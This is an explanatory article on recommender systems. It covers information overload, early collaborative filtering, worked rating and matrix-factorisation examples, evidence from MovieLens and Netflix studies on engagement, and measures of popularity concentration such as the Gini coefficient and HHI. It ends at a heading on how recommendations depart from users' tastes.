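# Recommender systems, information overload and the concentration of attention on popular items

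## What information overload is and how a recommender system works

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a person will want and decides what they see, and in what order. Shops, video and music services, news sites and social networks all use them. Recommender systems produce the rows of films on Netflix's homepage and the "frequently bought together" box under a product in an online shop. These services hold far more items than anyone could look through, and the usual argument for recommenders is that they save people from having to search through them all.

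People now make many of their choices through recommender systems. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) write that Netflix's recommender drives about 80% of viewing on the service, where people watched some 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. The 80% figure is only a rough estimate, because all of them worked for Netflix during the project and the figure seems to come from a 2015 company paper.

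### Overload, search cost and choice overload

Information overload means having more information or options than one can process well in the time available. A thousand-page manual can overload someone who needs to fix a machine immediately, but not someone with a free month to read it. *Factors Predicting Information Overload During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Digital Age* uses much the same definition and describes how overloaded people become overly selective, ignore large amounts of material, lose sight of how details relate to the whole, and need more time to learn.

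Search cost is the time and effort of inspecting options. *Digital Economics* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2019), a review of how digital technology changes economic activity, defines it more broadly as the cost of looking for information. Search can be costly without causing overload. Ringing three plumbers for quotes is tedious, but three quotes are not too many to compare. Search costs are much lower online, but they are not zero. The review cites surprisingly large estimates of the cost of one extra click, which means that shoppers stop looking sooner than they would if search cost almost nothing.

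Choice overload is the narrower claim that adding options makes people choose less often or less happily. The evidence for it is mixed. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) found an average effect of virtually zero, while *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) found a significant effect after accounting for the circumstances of the choice. A recommender could be useful even if choice overload is rare, because someone with ten thousand films and one free evening still has to find one worth watching.

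Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1971 essay that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared this to a pair of rabbits his neighbours bought, which bred until the neighbourhood was rich in rabbits and poor in lettuce. Because attention is scarce, somebody has to decide how to allocate it. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes the essay at length.

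Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the receiver. Simon used to suggest that his friends calculate what their newspaper cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, but they didn't cancel their subscriptions. He also argued that a new computer or department reduces the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it puts out, and that a good information system for managers should cut the time they spend receiving information rather than deliver everything they might need. This is also a fair standard for a recommender, which takes in a whole catalogue and should put out a short list. It is unclear whether a homepage with dozens of rows to scroll through meets that standard.

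### Filters for email and Usenet

Engineers began building such filters when people were getting more email than they could handle. *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues, 1992) describes Tapestry, an experimental mail system at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Mailing lists were the standard remedy, but the existing lists rarely matched any one person's interests. Filters that searched for words in the text did better. Tapestry also let people record their reactions to what they read, which other people's filters could then use. Goldberg and colleagues called this collaborative filtering. For example, a user who wanted the good documents from a busy technical newsgroup but could not describe them in keywords could ask for "documents replied to by Smith, Jones or O'Brien".

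That works only for someone who already knows that Smith, Jones and O'Brien have good judgement. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) removed this requirement in *GroupLens*. Their system worked on Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion boards that by then had more than 8,000 groups and over 100 megabytes of new text a day. Readers already had some defences, such as moderators and "kill files", which were lists of authors or phrases to hide. GroupLens also let readers score each article from 1 to 5. A server identified readers with similar past scores, on the principle that "people who agreed in the past will probably agree again", and predicted how each reader would score each new article. Readers did not need to know who the like-minded readers were, and pseudonyms worked as well as real names.

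Resnick and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in their system, most of which have lasted. The server could not make predictions about an article that nobody had read, so readers had good reason to wait for someone else to read it first. In a four-person trial at the University of Minnesota, the film newsgroup was so busy that no participant would read even a quarter of it, and it was quickly dropped from the trial. A few low early ratings could also bury an article, because the people who would have liked it never opened it.

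Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab had a wider ambition. The abstract of Maes's 1994 article "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload", quoted in Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet, describes software that acts as a "personal assistant" and learns its skills from the user. Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of lecture notes on the article, lists four ways an agent can learn: watching the user, getting feedback, taking explicit instructions, and asking other people's agents. MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* describes systems that Maes's group had built by 1995. Maxims observed how its owner handled email and suggested what to do with each message. NewT gave each user several agents that searched Usenet for topics such as politics or sport. HOMR applied the GroupLens idea to music, making recommendations by surveying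 users and finding others with the most similar tastes.

Filtering software is one of several remedies for information overload. *Strategies for managing information overload* (Kashlot, Ruthven and Moshfeghi, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of such remedies. The remedies included recommender systems and dashboards, personal habits such as avoidance, training in handling information, and simpler communication at the source.

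### The long-tail hope

In the 2000s people began to hope that recommender systems might do more than relieve information overload. By finding the few things each person would like in an enormous catalogue, they might also change which things sell. Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, named the idea in an October 2004 article, "The Long Tail". When a shop's items are ranked from most to least consumed, a few hits come first, followed by a middle tail of moderately popular items and a long tail of very many items that hardly anyone buys. A physical shop has limited shelves and has to favour what sells, but an online shop can list millions of products, and easy search lets customers find the obscure ones, so demand should move from the hits towards the niches. Recommenders were especially important to this hope because people can't search by name for things they have never heard of. Klimashevskaia,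 Jannach and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, still count greater visibility for the long tail among the technology's main promises.

Early evidence supported the long tail idea. In *Goodbye Pareto Principle, Hello Long Tail*, Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester (2011) studied a retailer that sold both online and offline. Goldfarb and Tucker report that customers found more variety online and also bought more of it.

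But easier search can also concentrate sales on hits. If customers broadly agree on which product is best, and an extra copy costs nothing to make, then everyone buys the best product once they can find it. Economists call this the superstar effect. Goldfarb and Tucker also describe a model in which hits and niche products both gain at the expense of those in between, because some products are better by everyone's standards while others suit particular tastes. So theory alone does not settle whether easier search concentrates sales or spreads them out. In their reading, it depends on the search process that a firm chooses to build, and the recommender is a large part of that process.

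### From logged behaviour to a page, and back

When a returning viewer opens a video app, the service already has a log of what she played, how long she watched, what she searched for and what she gave a thumbs-up. She supplied most of this without meaning to rate anything. Netflix trains its models on signals that include plays, viewing time and thumbs. Aridor and colleagues describe these signals as stand-ins for the company's long-term goal of keeping members subscribed.

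A first stage then picks candidates, the items worth a closer look. This stage exists mostly because running a careful model on a full catalogue for every visitor would be slow and expensive. Tapestry had the same problem with its stream of documents. It ran a simple yes-or-no filter over everything, put the documents that passed into a "little box" for each user, and used a more elaborate program to set priorities only among those. Present-day services may use rough rules for the first pass, such as similarity to recent plays, popularity in the viewer's country or a recent release date. These rules can be crude, yet an item that fails this stage cannot appear on the page, however well the later model would have scored it.

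Next a model scores each candidate, typically by estimating how likely this viewer is to play it or finish it. A ranker may then sort the candidates by score alone, or it may adjust the order so that the viewer does not get five near-identical thrillers one after another. Then the service lays out the page. At Netflix, one algorithm selects and orders the rows, and separate rankers order the titles inside each row, so a film's chance of being seen depends on its position in its row and the row's position on the page.

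The log records how the viewer responds, or that they closed the app. Klimashevskaia and colleagues point out that items near the top of a list get more exposure, meaning they appear in front of more users whether or not anyone picks them, and that people are more likely to consume them for that reason alone. The next round of training uses the new log, which creates a feedback loop in which recommendations change the behaviour that later recommendations are trained on.

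The log therefore contains little information about films the viewer never saw on the page, though she may have loved them. Resnick and colleagues had recognized this problem by 1994. To compare two prediction methods fairly, they planned to have test participants read and rate every article in a fixed set, including those that neither method would have recommended. A commercial service can hardly ask its customers to do the same.

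### How the scoring works, on a table of three people

In this invented example of the scoring step, three people have rated films from 1 to 5, and Ana has not seen the nature documentary.

| | Heist film | Space opera | Courtroom drama | Nature documentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 3 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cleo | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

A system that gave everybody the same score would average Ben's 4 and Cleo's 1 to get 2.5 and leave the documentary off Ana's list.

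Collaborative filtering uses patterns in what many users consumed or rated, and the Resnick and colleagues version goes like this. First, compare Ana with each of the others on the three films that both have seen. All three people average 3 on those films. Ana and Ben go above and below their averages on the same films, so their correlation is +1, the highest possible. Ana and Cleo go in opposite directions every time, which gives −1. Then see how far each of the others departed from their average on the documentary, and weight that departure by the correlation. Ben was one point above, which counts as +1. Cleo was two points below, but since Cleo's tastes run opposite to Ana's, this counts as +2. Add the weighted average to Ana's own average:

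predicted rating = 3 + [(+1)(4 − 3) + (−1)(1 − 3)] ÷ (1 + 1) = 3 + 1.5 = 4.5

The documentary now looks like an excellent choice for Ana. The calculation uses only the numbers in the table, not whether something is about animals or robberies, so the same method works for news articles, records and saucepans.

Comparing people pair by pair takes more computation as a service grows. Matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering, avoids this by giving each user and each item a short list of numbers. A user's score for an item is the product of the first numbers in the two lists, plus the product of the second numbers, and so on. Two numbers each are enough for this table. Ana gets (2, 1), Ben (1, 1) and Cleo (−2, 1). The heist film and the documentary each get (1, 3), the space opera (−1, 3) and the courtroom drama (0, 3). Ana's score for the heist film is then 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, which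 matches her actual rating. The lists also reproduce the other ten known ratings and predict a 5 for the blank cell.

The program starts with arbitrary numbers, compares the scores they produce with the known ratings, and adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the errors are small. Nobody specifies what the numbers stand for. In this example, the first number has come to represent a taste that ranges from heists to space, and an item's second number is roughly how much people like it in general. The two methods give slightly different scores, 4.5 and 5, and only Ana's own rating would show which is closer.

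Real tables are much larger and almost entirely blank. The program has little data on items with few ratings, which is one source of popularity bias, the tendency of a recommender to show popular items more than users' tastes warrant.

### What newer models add

Matrix factorisation in this form ignores the order of events in a person's history. A sequence model processes the events in order and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word, so a month of cartoons followed by three war films can lead to a different page from the same titles in reverse order. Aridor and colleagues describe a progression from early collaborative filtering through matrix factorisation and deep learning to recent sequence models and foundation models. A foundation model is a large model that a service trains on broad interaction data and then reuses across many tasks, instead of training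 every component from scratch. The short lists of numbers are still used in these newer systems, where they are called embeddings, but a much bigger network produces them.

Day-to-day progress is more modest. Netflix's changes to its system over two months in 2025 included a ranker that predicts several kinds of response at once, new weights for the actions the system learns from, specialised rankers for particular parts of the interface, and updated embeddings. Each change was meant to get a clearer signal from data the company already had.

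The value of the newer models is harder to estimate. Aridor and colleagues cite an estimate by Zielnicki and others that members would play something on 4% fewer days if the service returned to matrix factorisation. The economic loss would be about as large as that from going back further, from matrix factorisation to a popularity-ranked list, which shows everyone the same most-watched titles. The 4% figure comes from a statistical model of viewers' choices. It measures engagement, which is use such as plays, clicks or hours, and people can use a service more without being better off.

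A recommender that served each person well could still make people's choices more alike. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) separates effects on individuals from effects on the whole system for this sort of reason. If a service introduces all its members to the same five unfamiliar films, each member watches a wider variety of films, but the members' viewing becomes more alike. In 1994, Resnick and colleagues feared nearly the reverse, that readers would split into small tribes with nothing in common.

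There are therefore two questions to answer separately. The first is whether recommender systems relieve overload, so that people spend less effort finding things they are glad to have found. The second is whether these systems concentrate attention on items that were already popular or spread it to less popular ones.

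## How recommendation makes choosing easier, and how well it works

Suppose that 2% of the titles in a video catalogue would suit a particular viewer this evening. If she inspects titles at random, she will need to look at 50 on average to find a suitable one, because the average number of tries needed for a success is 1 divided by the chance of success on each try, and 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. If a recommender gives her a list on which 20% of the titles suit her, the average falls to 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. At half a minute per title, her average search falls from 25 minutes to two and a half.

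The recommender doesn't have to be very accurate to do this. Four out of five titles on its list don't suit her, but the list still has ten times the proportion of suitable titles that the catalogue has.

Some searches take much longer than average. After looking at 50 random titles, 36% of viewers in this position would still have found nothing, and most people give up well before that. If the viewer stops after 20 titles, she has a 33% chance of finding something in the catalogue and a 99% chance with the list. A recommender can therefore save her time or make her more likely to find a film before she gives up.

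Economists have a standard rule for when a search is worth starting. It comes from a 1979 model by Martin Weitzman in which someone faces a set of closed boxes and pays to open each one. Auster and Che (2026), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, give the version in which a box holds either a prize or nothing. If the prize is worth u, the chance of finding it in a box is p, and opening the box costs c, then the box is worth opening when

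u − c/p > 0.

If a suitable film is worth 20 minutes of browsing to our viewer, the net value of searching the raw catalogue is 20 − 0.5/0.02 = −5 minutes, so she does better not to look. For the recommended list it is 20 − 0.5/0.2 = 17.5 minutes, so she looks. The search time saved can therefore justify a recommender by itself, provided the recommender has enough information about her to raise the share of suitable titles. This holds even in a model where extra titles never hurt the viewer because she is free to ignore them.

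### Do extra options put people off?

Choice overload would strengthen the case for recommenders. The best-known evidence for it is the jam study by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), who set up a tasting table with either 24 jams or 6 in a grocery shop. About 30% of the shoppers who stopped at the table bought a jar when it had 6 jams, compared with about 3% when it had 24. Auster and Che also cite research in which employees were less likely to join a retirement plan when it offered more funds.

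Later experiments often failed to replicate this result. Scheibehenne and colleagues found an average effect near zero across 50 of them, but Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025) point out in *Let Me Think About It* that the results varied widely, with extra options hurting people in some experiments and pleasing them in others. In 2015, Chernev and colleagues tried to explain this variation and identified four factors that matter: how complex the set of options is, how difficult the task is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and what they are trying to achieve. Someone who wants the best possible film and has no idea what she is in the mood for should suffer more from a long list than someone who wants any decent comedy.

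Yeganloo and colleagues gave 2,248 people in the UK £2.50 each, split over two rounds, to keep or give to charities from a list of either 5 or 40. They expected the long list to reduce donations. Among people who could pick only one charity, those who saw 5 gave 62.9 of their 100 tokens in a round and those who saw 40 gave 66.3, a difference of about 4p. Letting people divide their money among several charities had a larger effect, about 23p. Preselecting a charity to make the decision easier had no detectable effect on donations. People with the long list were more satisfied with their choice, although they also found choosing harder and felt more regret.

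This is decent evidence against a general law of choice overload, but the study's design made overload less likely. Participants first picked a cause, such as animal welfare or housing and hunger, and then saw only charities for that cause. The researchers did this to reduce uncertainty about preferences, one of the conditions that Chernev and colleagues had identified as contributing to overload. They also recruited only people who had given at least £50 to charity in the past year. Much of the filtering has already been done for someone who faces 40 relevant options in a category she chose. A film catalogue with thousands of titles and no categories would be a harder test. Yeganloo and colleagues also describe an Indonesian study that found the opposite. Donors there chose among individual people, each with a photograph and a story, and gave most when they saw three, less with eight and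 still less with ten.

Auster and Che offer an explanation of how extra options could do harm. In their model, a person searches boxes for a prize without knowing how likely each box is to hold one, and she wants to limit the regret she could feel afterwards. Her worst case is one good option hidden among many bad ones. She worries about searching too much, too little or in the wrong place.

Suppose every title takes the same time to check. If one film in a set of n is right for her and she searches in random order, she will open (n + 1)/2 titles on average before she finds it. With 100 titles at half a minute each, that is about 25 minutes. The film is worth only 20 minutes to her, so she doesn't start, even if she is certain that it is there. With 5 titles, the search takes a minute and a half. More titles make her less likely to begin, and in this model she gives up because she doesn't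 know where to look. A recommendation helps by giving her a place to start. Auster and Che show that overload can follow from a reasonable way of handling uncertainty. However, the near-zero average effect across experiments suggests that many people don't choose this way, at least among the options researchers have given them.

If all 20 films on a shortlist would suit a viewer, she no longer has to search, but she may find it hard to choose between them. Bollen, Knijnenburg and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Understanding Choice Overload in Recommender Systems* by using matrix factorisation to recommend films to people in lists of 5 or 20, which varied in quality. People found a long list of good films more attractive than a short one but also harder to choose from, and the two effects roughly offset each other. They spent longer looking through the long list and were not reliably more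 satisfied with the film they picked. This suggests that a service whose predictions are already good gains little by showing more of them at once.

### Being shown a film and learning about it

A recommendation shows someone a film they might not have thought of and gives them a reason to believe they would like it. On most services both happen at once, so researchers can't separate the two effects using only the log of what people played.

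Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of recommending a film from the effect of exposure alone. They ran it on MovieLens, a free website where people rate films and get suggestions. MovieLens doesn't show films or send people to services that do, so it has no commercial reason to favour one title over another. For each participant, the researchers ranked the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and split the ranking into consecutive trios. They randomly assigned one film from each trio to a recommendation group, one to an exposure-only group and one to a control group. Each participant therefore had three groups of 250 films with similar predicted ratings.

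The site then filled its row of eight "top picks" only from the recommendation group. When participants visited, they answered a survey about ten films drawn from the recommendation and exposure-only groups. It asked whether they had seen each film and, if not, what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were. The survey showed each film's title and poster but no predicted rating, so it drew attention to the film without recommending it. Control films appeared in neither the top picks nor the survey. The experiment ran for about six months in 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 people.

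Participants watched 1.2% of the control films. Exposure alone raised this to about 1.4%, and recommendation raised it to about 3%. These figures cover only trios of films in which at least one appeared in the survey or the top picks. The effects were smaller across all 750 films because many films in the recommendation group never appeared in the top picks.

At face value, awareness alone accounts for only about a tenth of the effect, but that fraction depends on how watching is counted. MovieLens can't track what people watch, so the researchers relied on ratings and on dates that participants reported. The figures above use their stricter measure, which tries to exclude films that people had seen before the study. Under a looser measure that counts any new rating, exposure added 1.1 points and recommendation a further 1.3, nearly an even split. The stricter measure seems better, since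 being asked about a film in a survey may prompt people to rate something they saw years ago. However, a poster in a survey is weaker exposure than a place in the top row of the homepage, where people may see the same film on several visits. Some of the apparent effect of information could come from that greater prominence.

The survey answers give more direct evidence that information matters. People were more likely to watch films that they expected to like and felt sure about. Recommendations did not make people surer on average, but they did for films people had been very unsure about, and they moved expectations for those films towards the site's prediction. Recommendations also led people to look up more information. Participants opened the details page for 1.2% of control films, and recommending a film raised this by 4.5 percentage points, while the survey had no effect. A good part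 of the benefit may therefore come from telling people which films are worth a closer look before they decide for themselves.

In *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, a later version of the work, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) again conclude that information matters more than exposure, and report that it matters most for less experienced consumers. These consumers were less experienced only relative to other participants, since the experiment admitted only people who had already rated more than 100 films.

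### How much viewing depends on Netflix's recommender

MovieLens is small and its users are enthusiasts. The most detailed estimate for a mass service comes from Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026). *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* fits a statistical model of what people choose on Netflix to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million US members, who had roughly 7,000 titles to choose from. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

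The model treats each day as a single choice in which a member plays one title or nothing. Every title gets a score for every member:

score = match with the member's tastes + bonus if Netflix recommended the title.

The model learns tastes from the sequence of titles that the member has watched. The size of the bonus depends on the title and on where it appears, with separate values for the large banner at the top of the homepage, the 25 titles in the top left corner and the wider block of 100. The scores then become probabilities:

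chance of playing title j = exp(score of j) ÷ [1 + sum of exp(score) over all titles].

The 1 in the denominator stands for watching nothing. Engagement in this model is the chance that a member plays anything that day.

It is hard to measure how much a recommendation increases the chance that a member plays a title. Netflix recommends thrillers to people who like thrillers, so a member who plays a recommended thriller might have played it anyway. Zielnicki and colleagues address this by using the random variation that Netflix deliberately includes in its recommendations so that the system can learn. Because of this variation, two members with the same history sometimes see different titles. If members who see a title play it more often than those who don't, the model counts the difference as an effect of the recommendation.

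To check the model, they also ran a true experiment. For five weeks, they made some categories of title, such as scripted or unscripted shows, more prominent and others less so in eight groups of about a million members each, then measured where the viewing went. If some titles lose 100 plays when they are made less visible and another title picks up 8 of those, the "diversion ratio" to that title is 8%. The model's predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones, which is a good result for a model of this kind and the main reason to take the rest of the estimates seriously.

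Zielnicki and colleagues then used the model to simulate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with something simpler.

| Replacement | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% |
| Popularity-ranked list | −12% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% |

If engagement with Netflix's current recommendations is set at 100, in simulations it would be 84 with random lists, 88 with the same popular titles for everyone, and 96 with matrix factorisation. Moving from popular titles to matrix factorisation, a basic form of personalisation, therefore accounts for half of the total gain over random lists, and everything Netflix has added since accounts for another quarter. In the simulations, viewing would also be concentrated on fewer titles with popular lists or matrix factorisation than with the current system.

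Netflix's recommender may drive about 80% of viewing, but the model predicts that members would still watch something on most of their usual days if the recommendations were random. Many people who click on a title in a row of recommendations would otherwise have searched for it by name or watched something else. The simulations also leave the "continue watching" row unchanged, so members could still resume a series.

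Nobody tried these replacements on live members, and the true losses could be larger or smaller than estimated. Zielnicki and colleagues consider their figures probable lower bounds, because members who got bad recommendations would learn to distrust them. But they compared Netflix's system with a plain, untuned version of matrix factorisation, and a well-tuned one might have come closer. The validation experiment doesn't settle whether the estimates are too high or too low, since it changed members' recommendations only about as much as Netflix's routine tests do. Filling the whole homepage with random titles is a much bigger change, so the model has to extrapolate to estimate its effect.

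### Finding the right viewers

The model can also break down the difference in viewing between a member to whom Netflix recommends a title and an average member to whom it doesn't. In an invented example that matches the published proportions, an average member plays a title on 1 day in 1,000 without a recommendation and on 3 days in 1,000 with one. The members to whom Netflix actually recommends the title are much more interested in it, and would play it on 16 days in 1,000 without the recommendation and on 30 with it.

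The gap to explain is 30 − 1 = 29. *Selection* accounts for 15 of this, because the chosen members were already more likely than the average member to play the title (16 − 1). *Exposure* accounts for another 2, the boost from recommending the title to an average member (3 − 1). *Targeting* accounts for the remaining 12, the extra boost from recommending it to the chosen members (14 − 2). Zielnicki and colleagues' actual shares are 51.3% selection, 6.8% exposure and 41.9% targeting.

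They stress that selection and targeting together make up 93% of the gap, which shows how well Netflix picks its audience for each title. Selection is viewing that the chosen members would have done anyway, so the 93% is not the share of viewing caused by recommendation. Only exposure and targeting are effects of the recommendation itself, and together they make up just under half the gap.

The large share for targeting also partly results from how the model works. The model gives a title the same bonus for every member, so keen members respond more strongly in the model because of their tastes and the other titles on offer. It doesn't allow for some people following recommendations more readily than others, and Zielnicki and colleagues say readers should bear this in mind when interpreting the simulations.

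Targeting helped moderately popular titles most. Very popular titles appeal to nearly everyone, so it matters less who sees them, and the most obscure ones may have too small an audience for the system to find. Moderately popular titles have a sizeable group of people who would enjoy them but might never come across them, and the search-cost account implies that recommendations help most in such cases. The result fits the original long-tail hope less well, since that hope included the most obscure items too.

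With the older matrix factorisation method, selection, exposure and targeting would instead each explain roughly a third of the gap. This method would show titles to people they suit less well, so more of its effect would come from the titles simply appearing on the page.

### Why people still spend 12 minutes searching

Many people say they still don't find something to watch quickly, despite the evidence that recommenders work well. Gracenote, a Nielsen business that sells data about films and programmes, published a survey of streaming viewers in November 2026. According to *Gracenote* (Keys, 2026), an article about the results on the trade site TheDesk, the average viewer spends 12 minutes searching for something to watch, and nearly half of respondents said this takes longer than it did a year earlier. About 19% sometimes give up on watching television altogether when they can't find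 anything.

There are good reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Gracenote sells to companies that want to make programmes easier to find, so it benefits when finding them looks like a serious problem. People are also poor at estimating how long they spend on everyday activities. The averages vary between surveys too, so a difference of a minute or two means very little. A year earlier, Gracenote (2025) reported an average of 14 minutes across six countries, with 12 in the US and 26 in France. MediaPost's *Viewers Want Better TV Search, Get Chatbots Instead* cites another Gracenote report that gives 14 minutes for the US.

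Still, choosing could easily remain hard even with good recommenders, because each one covers only its own service's catalogue. A viewer with four subscriptions has four homepages, each with a decent shortlist, and nothing to help her decide which to open first. As in the earlier example, 20% of the titles on each list may suit her, but to find the best film available she has to compare all four lists. Nearly three quarters of the people in the 2026 survey wanted a single guide to everything. Such a guide would also help people who already know what they want to watch, since nearly 52% of sports fans struggled to find the channel or app showing a particular game.

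The five largest subscription services also enlarged their combined catalogues by 17% between January and September 2025, according to Gracenote figures reported in MediaPost's *Streaming's Fragmentation Problem Deepens As Viewers Spend More Time Searching For Shows*. If catalogues grow as fast as recommenders improve, people could spend as long searching as before.

Search time alone also doesn't show that recommendation has failed. Nobody knows how long the same people would search without recommenders. The simple model at the start of this section suggests that they could search for much longer, or give up sooner, which would make the recorded search time shorter. Some people also enjoy browsing. The complaint that searching now takes longer is more worrying than the 12-minute figure, but it relies on people remembering how they spent their evenings a year ago.

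### More viewing and better-off viewers

The Netflix results concern engagement, and Zielnicki and colleagues explicitly make no claims about how much members benefit. They expect that if more members stay subscribed, that should partly reflect a benefit to members, but their model can only be used to estimate how recommendations change what people play, not to determine why.

The model counts a day of engagement whenever someone watches for a set number of minutes, whatever the reason. A member who plays a film because the recommendation correctly suggested that she would love it counts the same as one who plays the first thing on the screen because he is too tired to look further, and regrets it an hour later. The model also compares a play with watching nothing on Netflix, which might mean a boring evening or dinner with friends. If a recommendation draws someone away from the dinner,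 engagement goes up even though she may well be worse off. Engagement also doesn't show whether people would endorse their own viewing on reflection.

Engagement figures can also miss benefits. Suppose a member would have found a certain film after 12 minutes of searching, and the recommender shows it to her after two. She watches the same film either way, so engagement is unchanged, but she saves ten minutes. Saving people time was the original argument for recommenders, and it is the benefit these figures measure worst.

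Researchers have to measure directly whether people are better off, which is easier in an artificial market than on a real service. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Stars*, measured this in a large online experiment on product ratings. When consumers agreed on which product was better, ratings made them better off by steering more of them to it. When tastes differed, ratings didn't help, for much the same reason that averaging Ben's and Cleo's scores gave Ana poor advice about the nature documentary. Algorithmic recommendations did help in that case, and so did ratings filtered to suit the consumer.

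## How concentration and diversity are measured

Researchers use many measures of how much recommender systems concentrate attention, and on the same data one can rise while another falls. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026), by Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues at Amazon Music, sorts the usual measures into three groups: how popular the recommended items are, how unevenly recommendations are spread across the catalogue, and how far a user's recommendations depart from that user's own taste for popular items.

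"Popularity bias" also has more than one meaning. Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, use it for a skew in the data, such as in the MovieLens ratings, where about 20% of the films have around 65% of the ratings. Abdollahpouri (2020), in *Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, uses it for a system's tendency to recommend popular items even more often than their popularity warrants. If those 20% of films also got 65% of the recommendations, the data would be biased in the first sense, but the system would not be biased in the second. The system could still recommend popular films to people who don't want them, so researchers also need a measure that accounts for each user's taste.

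### How popular the recommended items are

Let s(i) be the number of times people have played, bought or rated item i. Then

average recommendation popularity = sum of s(i) over the recommended items ÷ number of recommended items.

If a service recommends three films with 900, 90 and 30 plays, the average is 340. Most of that comes from one hit, so some researchers average the logarithms instead, which is equivalent to about 134 plays in this example. Schirmer and colleagues' formula counts each film once, however many users' lists it appears in. Other studies average over those lists, so a film counts every time it appears.

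The average play count of recommended items is easy to compute but hard to interpret. It rises over the years even if the recommender never changes, because play counts accumulate. It also doesn't capture repetition. A service that recommended the same obscure documentary to every member would score very low, although all its recommendations went to a single film.

### How unevenly recommendations fall across the catalogue

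The simplest measure of spread is coverage:

coverage = number of different items recommended ÷ number of items in the catalogue.

An item counts as covered whether the system recommends it once or a million times. The Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) take account of how often each item appears. To get the Gini coefficient, rank the n items from least to most recommended, and let r(i) be the number of recommendations that item i in this ranking receives:

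Gini = sum of (2i − n − 1) × r(i) ÷ [n × sum of r(i)].

The bracket (2i − n − 1) is negative for items in the bottom half of the ranking and positive for those in the top half. If every item gets the same number of recommendations, the two halves cancel and the result is 0. The result moves closer to 1 as the top half gets a larger share of the recommendations.

The HHI uses each item's share of all recommendations:

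HHI = sum of (share of item i)².

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the probability that two recommendations drawn at random, with replacement, are for the same item. One divided by the HHI is the number of equally popular items that would produce the same HHI, so an HHI of 0.10 is equivalent to ten items with 10% of recommendations each.

Researchers can apply the same formulas to plays or sales instead of recommendations. The results may differ because people ignore much of what a service shows them.

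Two hypothetical catalogues have 100 titles each. In catalogue A, ten titles each get 10% of the recommendations and the other 90 get none. In catalogue B, one title gets 91% and the other 99 split the remaining 9% equally.

| | Catalogue A | Catalogue B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10% | 100% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| HHI | 0.10 | about 0.83 |

B has perfect coverage because every title appears somewhere, and its Gini coefficient is the same as A's. Of these three measures, only the HHI shows that one title dominates B. It puts B at the equivalent of about 1.2 titles with equal shares, compared with ten for A. Shannon entropy, another common measure, gives small titles more weight than the HHI does and puts B at about two.

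The HHI is better than the Gini coefficient for measuring whether a few hits dominate, but it reveals little about small titles because squaring a tiny share makes it almost vanish. The Gini coefficient takes those titles into account, so it is sensitive to how many of them the researcher counts. If ten titles split all consumption equally and the rest get none, the Gini is 0 in a catalogue of ten, 0.90 in a catalogue of 100 and 0.99 in a catalogue of 1,000, while the HHI stays at 0.10. If a music service adds a million tracks that nobody plays, its Gini coefficient will rise even though listening has not changed.

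### One person's variety and everyone's

Suppose that four people each play a different title twice. Each title has a quarter of the eight plays, so the HHI is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Then a recommender introduces all four people to the same hit, and each of them plays their old title once and the hit once. The hit now has half the plays and each old title has an eighth:

HHI = 0.5² + 4 × 0.125² = 0.3125.

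Each person now plays two titles instead of one, so individual diversity has risen. Aggregate diversity has fallen, because the combined plays are less evenly spread across titles. The four people used to have no titles in common, and now they share half their listening. A service could truthfully tell each of them that it had broadened their tastes, even though it had halved the audience for the four old titles.

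Papers don't all use these terms the same way. Schirmer and colleagues list "aggregate diversity" as another name for coverage. That measure gives the opposite result for the example, because people now play five titles rather than four. A reported increase in aggregate diversity may mean only that a few more items appeared at least once.

Pappalardo and colleagues point out that diversity can fall without concentration rising. Suppose four people each watch one film, and the films are a comedy, a western, a thriller and a documentary. A year later, they each watch a different thriller. The HHI is 0.25 both times, but the number of genres has fallen from four to one.

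### Filter bubbles

Filter bubbles and concentration are different problems, though people often mention them together. A filter bubble isolates someone from views that differ from their own. Pappalardo and colleagues classify filter bubbles as an effect on individuals and concentration as an effect on the whole system.

A market could have ten news sites of equal size, five on the left and five on the right, with every reader visiting all five sites on their own side and none on the other. Each site would get 10% of the visits, so the Gini coefficient would be 0 and the HHI would be 0.10, the lowest possible with ten sites, yet every reader would be in a filter bubble. If everyone moved to a single site that covered both sides fairly, the HHI would rise to 1 and the filter bubbles would disappear.

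Remedies for bubbles and for concentration can therefore conflict. Showing everyone the same few widely read articles might get people out of their bubbles, but it would concentrate attention further. The idea of a bubble fits films and music less well, because someone who listens only to jazz is missing other music rather than opposing views.

### How far recommendations depart from a person's own taste

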